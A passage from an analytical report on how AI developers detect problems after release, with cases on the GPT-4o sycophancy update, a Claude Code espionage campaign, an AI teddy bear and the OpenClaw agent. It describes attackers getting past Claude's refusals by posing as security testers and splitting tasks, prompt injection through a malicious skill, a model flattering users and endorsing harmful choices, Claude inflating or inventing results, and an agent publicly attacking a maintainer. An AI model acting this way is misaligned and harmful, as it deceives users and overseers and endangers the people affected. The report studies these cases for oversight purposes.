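| Cloud reseller | Depends on who runs the model; if the cloud company does, the requests go to its servers | On Claude Platform on AWS, retained data for the covered models; elsewhere, whatever the cloud company agrees to share | Anthropic on AWS; Stein and colleagues on hosting |
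| Downloadable weights | Nothing, unless whoever runs the copy reports back | Nothing | Stein and colleagues |

A developer that publishes a model's weights could also study traffic from its own API, if it offers the same model there, but that traffic would probably be a poor sample of how people use downloaded copies. Some people download a model because they don't want anyone to observe what they do with it, and others because they want to modify it.

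### The conflict with privacy

If the developer kept every request for a year, it could trace a series of wrong doses back to the model, which would benefit the patients in the hospital example. But their medical records would also sit for a year on the servers of a company they have never dealt with, and the hospital may have promised them that this would not happen. Customers with the most sensitive data are likely to be the keenest on zero retention, so monitoring would be weakest in some of the integrations where a mistake does the most harm.

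Anthropic's June rule prioritizes observation over confidentiality only for its most capable models. That limit makes sense when the danger comes from what a model can do, as with advanced cyber-attacks. It suits integrations less well, because a hospital can hurt a patient with an older, weaker model that it can still use without data retention.

Summaries are meant to spare developers this choice. Anthropic tells customers in *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* that Clio reveals trends without compromising individual privacy or customer confidentiality. Before releasing the pilot's data, Anthropic gave specialists at Imperial College London two weeks to try to identify users, and they identified nobody. However, they linked one group to a popular open-source project because the group's description repeated distinctive phrases.

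In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested their own copy of Clio on invented medical chats and found that an outsider could sometimes recover a person's medical history from the summaries. Anthropic considers such an attack possible but too difficult in practice to be a serious risk. Annamalai and colleagues reply that an audit is most informative when it assumes a stronger attacker than seems likely today, and that only formal mathematical guarantees of privacy would be enough. Tamkin and colleagues had already said that such guarantees are hard to combine with rich written descriptions. Annamalai and colleagues mention one system, Urania, that offers such guarantees.

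An experiment on a copy can't settle the dispute, which is about how difficult it would be to attack the real system. But the dispute gives Anthropic a reason to be cautious about extending these summaries to business customers, whose unannounced product plans the company also treats as confidential. After the audit, Anthropic said it would substantially raise the minimum number of users in each group, which protects people better but also removes more of the unusual uses that monitoring is supposed to find.

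### Collecting different information

Downstream providers could ease the conflict by sending totals instead of records. For example, a contract could require the bill-paying start-up to report figures on disputed payments. If the start-up also reported how many payments users had approved first, the developer would learn about both consequences and human checks, which even a complete log of requests would not show, and no invoice would leave the company. But totals cover only what someone thought to count. Nobody would have asked how many accounts were requesting the same keywords before the spam network came to light. The start-up would also be reporting on itself, with some reason to make the figures look good.

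An agreement with the downstream provider could go further and require a description of the model's permissions. It could also require the same random number on every request in a task, so that the developer could put the steps in order without knowing who the user was. This would address the problem of linking requests, which Anthropic wants companies and researchers to work on together. The main obstacle may be commercial, because model developers sell products of their own and a start-up has good reason not to describe its plans to a possible competitor. An independent body could collect the descriptions and pass on only the risks, but someone would have to fund it and give it access.

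Provenance marks, labels that show which model or agent produced a text or an action, would help people outside the supply chain. If every payment carried such a label, a utility company that received a strange payment could contact the developer directly, and the developer would not have to store everyone's requests in case of a complaint. Hugging Face could have used a label like this in July. Anthropic cites 2024 work by Chan and colleagues on agent identifiers, which had a similar aim. A label still would not show what permissions the agent had or whether anyone had approved the payment. Labeling also depends on the cooperation of whoever runs the model, and a person with downloaded weights can leave the label off.

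## Problems found in developers' own products: the GPT-4o update and the Claude Code espionage campaign

A developer can observe more in its own products than anywhere else, and it can replace the model there for every user without asking a downstream provider. The Code also requires signatories to monitor these products. If monitoring can replace testing anywhere, it should be able to do so here. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT within days of releasing it. In September 2025 Anthropic discovered that a hacking group, which it believes was sponsored by the Chinese state, had been using Claude Code to break into organisations' computers.

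### An update that flattered its users

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began rolling out a new version of GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The new version tried to win users' approval even at the expense of honesty. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* calls a model's single-minded pursuit of human approval sycophancy. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists worse effects than flattery: the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* repeats an example from Bloomberg in which ChatGPT wrote affirmations celebrating hunger at the request of a user who pretended to have an eating disorder.

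OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their replies and adjusting the model so that high-scoring replies become more likely. The score combines several signals, such as whether a reply is correct and whether it is safe. For this update, OpenAI added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users sometimes prefer replies that agree with them, so this signal can reward agreement. OpenAI's early assessment was that this signal and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy.

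So the fault came partly from training the model on usage data, in this case thumbs-up ratings, which are among the easiest data to collect after release.

### What OpenAI checked before the release

OpenAI describes four kinds of checks that it ran on new versions of the model at the time:

- Offline evaluations, which are sets of test questions that involve no users, covered subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality. The results generally looked good.
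- Safety evaluations mostly concerned harm that a malicious user could do directly, though they also covered the model's answers on topics such as suicide and health.
- Expert testers spent time talking to the model. Some of them felt that its behaviour was slightly off.
- In an A/B test, a small number of users received the new version, and OpenAI looked at their ratings, preferences and patterns of use. They seemed to like it.

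None of these checks measured sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time, and its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, explicitly discourages sycophancy. Its researchers were also studying related problems, such as emotional reliance, but OpenAI had not made their work part of the release process. The expert testers did not name sycophancy either, and some were more worried about the change in tone and style. OpenAI chose to rely on the favourable numbers over the testers' impressions, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

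The A/B test resembled monitoring on a small scale, and it had the same weakness as the training. If people like flattery, counting thumbs-up ratings makes flattery look like an improvement. A trial on millions of users would have measured their approval more precisely without fixing this weakness.

OpenAI could have run a targeted test for sycophancy without any users. It could have asked the model a few hundred questions with known answers, once neutrally and once with a wrong answer confidently stated in the prompt. The share of cases in which the model switched to the wrong answer would have been a rough measure of sycophancy. For the emotional side, testers could have written conversations in which someone announces a rash plan, and compared the old and new versions' replies. Such tests might not have caught the fault, but users noticed the change within days, so comparing the two versions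 would probably have shown it too.

### Five days from release to rollback

OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday 25 April and watched early usage, internal signals and user feedback over the weekend. By Sunday it was clear something was wrong. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with each conversation, to reduce the problem quickly. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI recognised the fault about three days after the first users received the update and removed it after about five. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of what had happened.

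It is harder to tell whether OpenAI or its users noticed the problem first, because OpenAI mentions both internal signals and user feedback without separating them. Users did complain, and OpenAI thanked those who had spoken up. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (Willison, 2025) reports that by 30 April the story was so prominent that several journalists had already contacted a blogger about it. Users had received little warning of the update because OpenAI expected it to be subtle and did not announce it proactively.

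Sycophancy was unusually easy for users to find because it appeared in ordinary conversations, and anyone could post an absurd example. A fault that affected only one in 100,000 users would have produced far fewer complaints. Even with sycophancy, the people at greatest risk may have been among the least likely to complain, since the model was telling them they were right.

The rollback fixed the product but could not undo anything people had done on the model's advice. OpenAI named mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky behaviour as concerns.

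### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's first account, which Willison called "relatively thin", promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, let more people test models before release and expand the company's evaluations. The second account, on 2 May, was more specific. OpenAI said it was adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It would also treat deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions and the A/B test looked good. It would sometimes let volunteers try a model before general release. OpenAI also promised to announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations.

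Experience after release clearly determined what the developer would test next. OpenAI also reassessed more than the faulty feature, since its new rules apply to every launch. However, both accounts were written within days of the rollback, so they describe plans and cannot show whether the new checks worked.

OpenAI also learned from the faulty release how much it mattered that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. This use had been less common a year earlier and had not been a main focus of the company's safety work. The conversations took place in OpenAI's own product, so a study of ordinary use could have revealed the trend before April and given the company a reason to test for sycophancy.

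### An attack system built around Claude Code

The attackers in Anthropic's case built software that directed many copies of Claude Code and connected them to security tools, most of them openly available. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) explains that a person chose the targets and the software divided each attack into small tasks, which Claude carried out without seeing the whole plan. People reviewed its work and approved the most important steps. Anthropic called the group GTG-1002 and estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. It also found that Claude frequently overstated its results and sometimes invented them, so the attackers had to check its claims.

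Anthropic trains Claude to refuse this kind of work. The attackers got round the training by claiming to work for legitimate security firms that were testing their clients' defences, and each task looked reasonable on its own.

The attackers integrated Claude Code, an Anthropic product, into a system with its own tools, instructions and purpose. Anthropic could observe what Claude did in each session, but the software that tracked the attack and combined the results belonged to the attackers. A developer's view can therefore be incomplete even for its own product, if someone builds that product into another system.

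### What Anthropic knew about the danger

Anthropic's tests had already shown that its models were becoming good at hacking. Logan Graham, who leads the company's Frontier Red Team, testified to Congress in December 2025 that his team had tracked these abilities since late 2022 by giving models the same hacking tasks one might give a person (House Committee on Homeland Security, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, 2026). Two years before the hearing, models failed most of the basic tasks. By 2025 they were beating people in some competitions.

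These tests measured what Claude could do, but not whether someone could deceive it into using those abilities in a real attack and avoid detection long enough to succeed. Anthropic's report on the campaign does not mention an earlier test in which someone posed as a security firm and spread an attack over many accounts, though Anthropic may have run one without publishing it. Such a test was certainly possible, because testers could have told Claude the same lie the attackers did.

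It is less clear what Anthropic could have done with the result, because a test could have revealed that the lie worked without showing how to tell liars from honest users. At the hearing, Representative Seth Magaziner suggested that any request for help in finding vulnerabilities should raise an immediate flag. But security staff make the same request for honest reasons. Anthropic wants them to use Claude to defend their systems, and it would be less useful to them if it refused everyone who asked.

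### Up to two weeks before detection

An automated detection system alerted Anthropic to the campaign in mid-September 2025, within two weeks of the first offensive activity that the company could confirm. Over the next ten days, staff investigated, banned accounts as they identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. Some of the attackers' accounts could therefore have remained active for more than three weeks. Anthropic told the public on 13 November.

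The investigation found that the attackers had targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. The attackers had already taken data from some of these victims, and closing the attackers' accounts could not recover it.

When Magaziner asked why detection had taken about two weeks, Graham told the House Committee on Homeland Security that the attackers had hidden where their traffic came from, split their work into harmless-looking parts and deceived the model about the purpose of the work. They had also used many accounts. Two weeks may be reasonable for finding a careful opponent, but it is slow compared with the attacks. In one example in Anthropic's report, Claude needed one to four hours to find and exploit a weakness, and the human operator spent at most ten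 minutes on it.

Anthropic responded mainly by improving its monitoring. It improved its classifiers for cyber misuse, began to build early-warning systems for autonomous attacks and worked on ways to investigate operations spread over many accounts. It also used the case to inform its policies on cyber harm. Its report does not mention repeating Claude's risk assessment or restricting what Claude Code could do. OpenAI could restore an older model without losing much that its users valued, but Anthropic had no equally simple remedy because the attackers had misused the same coding skills that honest customers wanted.

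### Doubts about the evidence

Security specialists immediately criticised Anthropic's report. The Stack quoted a consultant, "Kostas T", who complained that it gave defenders no indicators of compromise, which are traces that other organisations could look for in their own systems. When a US senator expressed alarm, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told him he was being "played by people who want regulatory capture", meaning companies hoping to shape regulation to their own advantage. According to TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*, critics also thought that Anthropic had played down the human role, and some suspected marketing. Anthropic itself had to correct a claim in the short web version of its report. It first wrote that the AI had made thousands of requests per second, then changed this the next day to thousands of requests,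 often several per second.

The argument over how much Claude did by itself makes little difference to the case for monitoring. Even if people did half the work, the attackers had used Claude for up to two weeks before Anthropic noticed. The missing technical indicators matter more, because without them or the victims' names, outsiders can't check Anthropic's account of the detection. Nearly everything known about it comes from Anthropic, including the date of the first attack, the number of targets and the automated alert.

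Graham confirmed the two-week figure under oath. He also testified that Anthropic had shared technical indicators with partners, including other AI developers. This only partly answers the complaint, because most potential victims are not partners. The basic story is still credible, because Anthropic would be unlikely to have admitted that several intrusions had already succeeded if it only wanted to advertise its monitoring.

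### Integrations that their builders hide

Anyone who used the new GPT-4o could encounter its sycophancy, and OpenAI could have tested for it because the company already knew that models could be sycophantic. The espionage system was visible only in a limited set of accounts, and its builders lied about its purpose. If Anthropic had kept a list of integrations declared by its customers, this system would have been missing or listed as security testing.

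The same problem affects most ways a developer might learn about integrations from its customers. Spies will sign a contract that requires notice of new uses and then ignore it. To find a hidden integration, a developer has to infer its purpose from patterns of behaviour, as Anthropic did with the spam network. This is the best argument for monitoring in either case, since no test before release could have shown that this system existed. But Anthropic's monitoring found the system only after it had harmed people, so it did not prevent the first intrusion.

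Testers can prepare for this type of attack without knowing who will build the next one. They can write their own version of the software, tell the model they work for an invented but respectable company, and see how much of the attack it will carry out. Such systems became known integrations under the Code when Anthropic published its report, so signatories with comparable models should normally include them in their tests. Anthropic's report could lead its competitors to change their tests, as the GPT-4o update led OpenAI to change its own.

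Monitoring also depends on which model the attackers choose. Graham said Anthropic was able to detect the group because it used an American company's model. If such groups had equally capable models of their own, he warned, "We simply won't see the attacks coming." He was arguing for limits on chip exports to China, a policy that would also hold back some of Anthropic's competitors. But his technical point is sound, and it also applies to anyone who downloads a capable model and runs it privately.

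### What happened in 2026

Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic banned 832 accounts for breaking its rules on cyber activity and used an analysis of them to update its classifiers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) reported that the operating model of the 2025 campaign had spread to every class of attacker the company had investigated, from state services to lone individuals. Freely available software now reproduces much of what GTG-1002 had to build. In one case, according to CyberScoop, Chinese undergraduates ran an operation that produced tools for exploiting security flaws.

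In one of the new cases, the attackers concealed themselves more effectively. Criminals linked to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, stole a company's keys for accessing AI services and used one of them for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. Requests made with a stolen key look like they come from its owner. Even a complete and honest list of integrations would be misleading here, because it would show the real customer and its legitimate product.

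Anthropic writes that it disrupted the activity in every case in the report. It found no malicious use of its most capable models, Fable and Mythos, apart from one case of illicit distillation (training another model on their output). This is encouraging, since Anthropic gives these models extra safeguards against harmful cyber tasks. The report also names the malware used by one espionage group and includes a section for indicators of compromise, the kind of information that critics had found lacking in 2025.

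This doesn't show that detection has improved since 2025. Anthropic's report covers only the most notable operations it found, so the number of cases is a poor guide to how many it missed. The stolen key isn't evidence of faster detection either, since the attackers used it for about three weeks. Staged attacks would be better evidence. Anthropic could hire testers to build hidden integrations and run them against consenting organisations without warning the monitoring team, then publish how many the team found and how long it took.

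## Problems found by outsiders: a talking toy and an open-source agent

OpenAI and Anthropic could use their own records to investigate the GPT-4o update and the espionage campaign. A developer sees less of a product someone else has built, and an outsider may be the first to find a fault in it. In November 2025 an American consumer group reported that a teddy bear running on an OpenAI model would discuss sex in detail. Two months later, security companies warned about OpenClaw, a free agent that people were rapidly connecting to their messages, files and email.

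### How PIRG tested the bear

*Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025) describes tests of toys with built-in chatbots. It is the 40th edition of a report on dangerous toys from the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group. The testers bought four toys for $494 in total, but one could not hold an internet connection. They asked the other three where to find things like knives and matches, raised subjects such as sex and drugs, and said that they had to leave. They questioned each toy both at the start of a conversation and later on, in sessions of ten minutes to an hour. No children took part, but specialists in child development reviewed the method.

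The bear, called Kumma, costs $99 and comes from FoloToy. It used GPT-4o unless the owner chose another model on a web page. In short conversations, Kumma tended to give a little information about a mature topic and then change the subject. It also told the testers where they might find knives, pills, matches and plastic bags. In longer conversations, its safeguards largely failed. When a tester mentioned a sexual topic, the bear explained it, asked about the tester's preferences and brought up subjects the tester had not mentioned.

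The other two toys, Curio's Grok (unrelated to xAI's model of that name) and Miko 3, refused more consistently. Curio doesn't state which model its toy uses, but its privacy policy lists OpenAI among the companies that may receive a child's data, so the toy may also use an OpenAI model. If so, the toymaker's own instructions and filters probably account for much of the difference.

### What OpenAI and FoloToy did

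Before publishing, PIRG asked OpenAI for its position on companies that use its models in children's products. OpenAI referred PIRG to its usage policies, which require customers to keep minors safe and not expose them to sexual or violent content. OpenAI also said it offers tools for detecting harmful content and monitors its services for violations.

PIRG released the report on 13 November. The next day, PIRG announced that OpenAI had suspended FoloToy for breaking its policies, according to CNN's *Sales of AI-enabled teddy bear suspended after it gave advice on BDSM* (2025). OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI toys* (2025) places the suspension in the following week, perhaps because OpenAI was still confirming it to journalists then. In a statement in Fox Business' *Watchdog group warns AI teddy bear discusses sexually explicit content, dangerous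 activities*, OpenAI claimed that its rules on minors apply to every developer using its API and that "we monitor and enforce them".

FoloToy stopped selling Kumma and began an internal audit. Its marketing director said the audit would cover the model's safety, content filters, data protection and safeguards for conversations with children, according to OODA Loop's *AI-Powered Stuffed Animal Pulled From Market After Disturbing Interactions With Children*. Fox News reports that FoloToy paused its other AI toys too and later claimed to have added new safeguards and better filters.

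Kumma was on sale again by December 2025. PIRG retested it that month and found that it no longer explained how to light matches or discussed sexual kinks (*Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*). Combs (2025) reports that the changes followed the audit. But FoloToy had also changed the model. According to AFP, its website said that Kumma now used a chatbot from Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. PIRG's retest therefore can't show whether the new filters or the new model fixed the fault. The suspension also limited OpenAI's monitoring, since OpenAI cannot observe a toy that runs on another company's model.

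### A use that OpenAI's rules already covered

OpenAI could easily have foreseen a talking toy. Mattel sold a conversational Barbie in 2015, though it could only speak lines that writers had prepared. OpenAI announced a partnership with Mattel in 2025, several months before PIRG's report, and more than 1,500 companies in China were already making AI toys. OpenAI's policy also already covered FoloToy's case. But PIRG noticed that OpenAI let toymakers build its models into products for young children, even though it told PIRG that nobody under 13 may use them.

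The way the safeguards failed was also predictable, because OpenAI had written in August 2025 that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and can weaken as a conversation grows. Anyone who took that warning seriously would have tested a toy in an hour-long conversation before selling it.

Testing the model on its own would not have been enough, because a model that discusses sex with an adult isn't necessarily faulty, while a teddy bear that gives a child the same answer is. To find this fault, a tester has to give the model a toy's instructions and then talk to it as a child might. OpenAI could have done this without knowing that FoloToy existed, and FoloToy could have done it with one of its own bears.

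OpenAI does not appear to have published any such test. As far as the public record shows, PIRG noticed the problem first, even though OpenAI was monitoring its API for violations. OpenAI may have already flagged FoloToy's traffic, but it acted only after the report came out. It did so within a day, but we can't infer from that how long children had been able to have such conversations. OpenAI announced that it had suspended one customer, but did not announce a reassessment of GPT-4o or a review of other toymakers. R.J. Cross, who co-wrote the report, told CNN that removing one product was "far from a systemic fix".

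This harm is outside the four risks that the Code of Practice requires every signatory to assess, so the case doesn't show that OpenAI failed to comply with the Code. As evidence about how problems are detected, it supports testing more than it first seems to. PIRG bought the finished bear and tested it, rather than watching families use it or waiting for a parent to complain. It could have run the same tests before any child owned one.

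### OpenClaw's rapid spread

Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, released the first version of OpenClaw in November 2025. In *Introducing OpenClaw*, he calls it a weekend project that began as "WhatsApp Relay". The software runs on the user's computer and connects to a model the user chooses, such as Claude, DeepSeek or one of OpenAI's models. The user sends requests through a messaging app, and the model decides which tools to use. OpenClaw can browse the web, shop, read and write files and send e-mails, according to Palo Alto Networks' *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis* (2026). It can also run commands on the computer.

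Few people noticed the project for two months. *Agents Unleashed* describes how it quickly became popular after someone posted about it on Hacker News, a technology forum, in late January 2026. The project was then called Clawdbot. Steinberger renamed it Moltbot on 27 January after Anthropic objected that the name was too close to Claude, and settled on OpenClaw two or three days later.

The usual measure of its growth is the number of stars on GitHub, the site that hosts the code. Palo Alto Networks counted over 85,000 at the end of January and wrote that they had accumulated in about a week. Fortune (2026) put the figure above 145,000 by early February. On 2 March it was 247,000. These figures show how quickly interest grew, but a star is only a bookmark, so they don't show how many people installed the software or gave it access to their e-mail.

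A six-monthly report to the AI Office is far too slow for an agent that spreads as quickly as OpenClaw did. If a developer had submitted a report on 15 January, its next would have been due on 15 July. OpenClaw went from near obscurity to 247,000 GitHub stars in the first seven weeks of that interval.

The Code also requires an earlier update when a model's use changes materially, but even that would have been late. Anthropic knew about the project by 27 January, because its lawyers had already complained about the name. If it had started new evaluations that day and taken the 20 business days the Code treats as appropriate, it would have finished on 24 February, about three weeks after OpenClaw passed 145,000 stars. Anthropic might also have argued that OpenClaw did not affect any systemic risk. That would have been debatable, since an agent that can run commands and obey a stranger's hidden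 instructions is relevant to both cyber-attacks and loss of control.

### Who found the security problems

Outsiders documented most of the problems. In late January, researchers at Cisco tested a third-party add-on for OpenClaw. The add-on, called a skill, was a folder of instructions for doing a particular task, and it made the agent send data to an outside server without the user's knowledge. Palo Alto Networks published its warning on 29 January. Tenable, another security company, reported that scammers had seized the project's old account names during the first renaming and used them to promote fake cryptocurrency. It also described fake Clawdbot extensions for a popular code editor that installed malware.

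These companies sell protection against such threats, so they had an interest in making OpenClaw sound alarming. But one of OpenClaw's maintainers also warned that it was far too dangerous for people who did not know how to use a command line.

Only some of the problems reveal anything about the models. The stolen account names and fake extensions would have been harmful whichever model people used. The malicious skill is more informative because the attack works only if the model follows the instructions in the folder. A developer could run the same skill with several models and see which refuse.

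Some reports came from people who had never used OpenClaw. In February an agent offered a change to matplotlib, a widely used charting program, and Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, declined it. The agent then published a blog post accusing him of prejudice. Willison concludes that the agent was running on OpenClaw. Shambaugh could describe exactly what the agent had done to him, but a person in his position usually cannot find out which model an agent uses or what its owner told it to do.

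### How the model developers responded

Anthropic's best-known response to OpenClaw was about its name. OpenAI hired OpenClaw's creator, Steinberger, who announced the move on 14 February and said a foundation would look after the project. In March, Chinese authorities restricted OpenClaw's use in government agencies, state-owned companies and banks because of security concerns.

No model developer appears to have published a reassessment of a released model because of OpenClaw. OpenClaw may have led developers to add similar agents to their tests for later models without announcing it, but outsiders can't confirm this.

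The developers also couldn't simply cut off one customer, as OpenAI had done with the toymaker FoloToy, because OpenClaw had a great many users, each with their own copy. A developer that blocked OpenClaw would have affected careful users along with careless ones, and any of them could have switched to another company's model. Training a model to ignore hidden instructions would protect users without cutting them off, but it takes longer and no developer can promise that it will always work.

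The warnings didn't lead OpenClaw's maintainers to make it safe by default either. When they released version 2.0 on 30 August, users still had to switch on the sandbox, which isolates untrusted code from the rest of the computer.

### A familiar kind of agent

OpenClaw began as a programmer's weekend project, and its rapid growth startled even experienced AI experts, according to Fortune. It may seem to prove that developers cannot foresee what people will build.

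But the kind of integration was familiar. Willison describes OpenClaw as an open-source version of the "digital personal assistant pattern". Anthropic had let Claude operate a computer since October 2024, and coding agents already read files and ran commands. Prompt injection was also a known problem. A tester who had never heard of OpenClaw could have covered the central danger by giving a model a mock inbox, a folder of private files and permission to send e-mail, then planting a malicious instruction in one of the messages.

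It would have been harder to predict how much access people would give the agent. Many seem to have connected everything at once instead of starting with a calendar and adding their e-mail later. Agents also began to encounter one another on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in late January. Any agent that read it was taking in text written by strangers' agents. A developer could have tested this too, but would have had less reason to think of it.

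OpenClaw was therefore a known type of integration that arrived sooner and on a larger scale than developers had prepared for. Monitoring was the better way to learn about the scale, and it was easy because the code, the star count and the warnings were all public. Anthropic had noticed the project. It was harder to decide what to do about it while it was still small.

### Collecting reports from the people affected

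PIRG tested three toys and Shambaugh encountered one agent, so neither could know how often other people had similar experiences. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to find out. Anyone affected by a particular AI system could report a problem with it, whether or not they use it. An administrator would combine the reports over time, look for patterns and act on them. The administrator could be the company that runs the system, an organisation that uses it, or an outside body such as a charity or government agency. Dai and colleagues know of no public scheme of this kind in mainstream use for AI.

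Their best example for downstream integrations is a hospital that uses an AI tool to write up doctors' appointments. Doctors report the tool's mistakes, along with its text and their corrections. From these reports, the hospital might find that the tool tends to make mistakes when a patient has to take medicine on a schedule, even though a single correction would probably look like an ordinary slip. The hospital could then warn its doctors and tell the tool's maker.

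Existing collections serve other purposes. Incident databases mostly record news events involving any AI system, so they show roughly how many events of a certain kind reached the press but little about how one system behaves. Bug bounties usually deal with one fault at a time. Clio, Anthropic's tool for summarising usage, covers ordinary conversations as well as bad ones, but nobody has asked the people in those conversations what went wrong.

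Collecting reports achieves little if nobody combines them. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau sends each complaint to the bank concerned, which must reply. Academics have found worrying trends in the complaints, but Dai and colleagues know of no resulting enforcement action or law. By contrast, drivers for ride-hailing companies pooled their pay data through a tool called FairFare, and the statistics helped them organise and influenced legislation.

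Complaint counts can mislead because some people complain more readily than others. Suppose that 10% of AI toys run on a certain model, but those toys draw 40% of complaints. The model may be worse, or its owners may just be quicker to complain. Suppose the administrator assumes that these owners complain at most twice as often as other owners about equally bad toys. If the toys were equally bad, those with this model would then draw at most about 18% of complaints (0.2 / (0.2 + 0.9)). A share of 40% would be hard to explain without a real difference between the models, provided there are enough complaints to rule out chance.

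Dai and colleagues earlier used this kind of reasoning to find groups that an algorithm treats unfairly. They state how much reporting rates might differ, then apply a sequential test, which lets the administrator check the evidence as each report arrives while keeping the risk of a false alarm below a chosen limit. The result still depends on the assumed difference in reporting rates. If owners of the suspect toys were six times as likely to complain, one would expect 40%.

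Dai and colleagues acknowledge other weaknesses. People can flood a scheme with false reports, and people who are harmed may not know it exists. A company that runs its own scheme can ignore the results or keep them secret, while an outside body can publish them but may run out of money or be unable to make the company act. Mozilla, a non-profit, collected reports from YouTube users about videos they regretted watching and found that the site's recommendations led to a disproportionate share of them. YouTube responded publicly but never disclosed whether it had changed anything as a result.

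### What makes a report useful as evidence about a model

A report can prove that a product is faulty without showing what is wrong with the model inside it. Kumma's step-by-step instructions for lighting a match came from Mistral Large, which the testers had selected in place of GPT-4o, but many accounts of the case left this out. OECD's *AI Teddy Bear Toy Pulled After Giving Harmful Instructions to Children* (2025), an AI-generated entry in the organisation's incident monitor, attributes such instructions to GPT-4o. It also states that the toy gave them to children, although only adults had tested it. An engineer who relied on this entry would look for the fault in the wrong company's model.

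Murray and colleagues did much better. They recorded which model was running, quoted the conversations and distinguished short sessions from long ones. But they presented the answers as a sample and did not report how many attempts each one took, so nobody can calculate a failure rate. They also tested GPT-4o only inside the toys, where FoloToy's instructions could have affected the answers.

OpenAI could have filled this gap by replaying each conversation in the transcripts 100 times with FoloToy's instructions and 100 times with instructions written for a careful children's toy. If the model had become explicit with both sets of instructions, OpenAI would have had a reason to change the model. If it had done so only with FoloToy's, better instructions might have been enough, and OpenAI could have required other toymakers to use them.

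To make such an experiment possible, a report should include:

- the product, the model and its version;
- the standing instructions, tools and permissions, as far as the reporter can discover them;
- the full exchange, including what came before the failure;
- the number of attempts and how many of them failed.

Outside testers are well placed to supply all of this for open-source agents, because they can download OpenClaw, read its instructions and run the same poisoned e-mail through several models. Evaluators with access under the Code could do this with real agents instead of building their own. Dai and colleagues mention two related proposals from 2025. Longpre and colleagues drew up a standard worksheet for disclosing flaws in AI systems, and Gailmard and colleagues studied what AI could learn from reporting systems in fields such as public health and transport.

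Ordinary users usually can't supply the technical details, and often they can't name the model. Murray and colleagues found OpenAI's name only in Curio's fine print, and couldn't determine which model Miko 3 used. A parent with a complaint would have had the same difficulty. Provenance labels would help, as they would have helped Hugging Face. A toymaker could print on the box the model's name and an address for reporting problems, and model developers could make this a condition of access.

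## How far tests before release can predict behaviour in use

A developer can learn from a good incident report what has already gone wrong, but before release has to estimate what will go wrong, often from a few thousand tests. Two short calculations with invented numbers show how much such tests can prove, and how much harm can occur before monitoring detects a problem.

### What 10,000 clean tests prove

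Even a model with few options has many configurations. Ten tools that can each be on or off, four permission levels and three kinds of user make 2¹⁰ × 4 × 3 = 12,288 configurations, so a developer that runs 10,000 tests can't try them all.

The developer can automate its tests and run more of them, but rare failures are harder to catch. If the model fails with probability p on each use, the chance that n independent tests all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−pn) for small p. This drops to 5% when pn is about 3, so after n tests with no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

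After 10,000 clean tests, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3 in 10,000. If people use the model a million times a day, the developer cannot rule out 300 failures a day. The developer would need three million clean tests to lower the bound to one failure a day, and nearly 37 billion to establish the same failure rate separately for every configuration.

Even this bound holds only if the tests resemble actual use. Ten thousand chatbot conversations without a failure provide almost no evidence about how an agent will behave when it controls a payment account.

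*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) compares models using the same calculation, volume of use times failure rate. It estimates the rate from 90 prompts and 9,000 replies per model. Models with similar scores on ordinary benchmarks can differ by a factor of ten or more in expected failures at scale. The estimates also depend on what counts as a failure, such as whether gibberish is included.

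### How many failures occur before monitoring detects one

Now suppose the developer relies on monitoring, which detects each harmful event with probability d. Let E be the expected number of events up to and including the first one it detects. At least one event has to happen. The monitor misses it with probability 1 − d, and the expected number of further events is then E again. So E = 1 + (1 − d)E, which gives E = 1/d.

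If d is 0.05, the developer should expect 20 harmful events by the time it detects one, and there is about a 5% chance that it misses the first 58. The volume of use affects only how long the developer waits. Twenty events take about an hour and a half at 300 harmful events a day, and 20 months at one a month.

Twenty events may be acceptable if each is small and reversible. If a fault in the bill-paying assistant costs a user €40 each time, the start-up can refund 20 users for €800 and correct the fault. Detecting events after they happen is not enough if the event is a successful biological attack, because even a perfect monitor (d = 1) would detect the first attack too late to prevent it. Monitoring could still help if it detected the preparations, but d would then have to be the chance of detecting them in time.

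The formula also assumes that the monitor has the same chance of catching every event. If it catches 10% of one kind of failure and none of another, equally common kind, its average detection rate is 5%. But the developer will never learn of the second kind from the monitor, however often it happens.

### Forecasting failures that no test has produced

A clean test can reveal more if the tester knows how close the model came to failing. A model that refuses a dangerous question may answer it once in 10,000 attempts. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call the chance that a particular query produces the behaviour its elicitation probability. The researchers, most of whom work at Anthropic, use these probabilities to forecast failures that have not yet appeared in testing. Their method has four steps:

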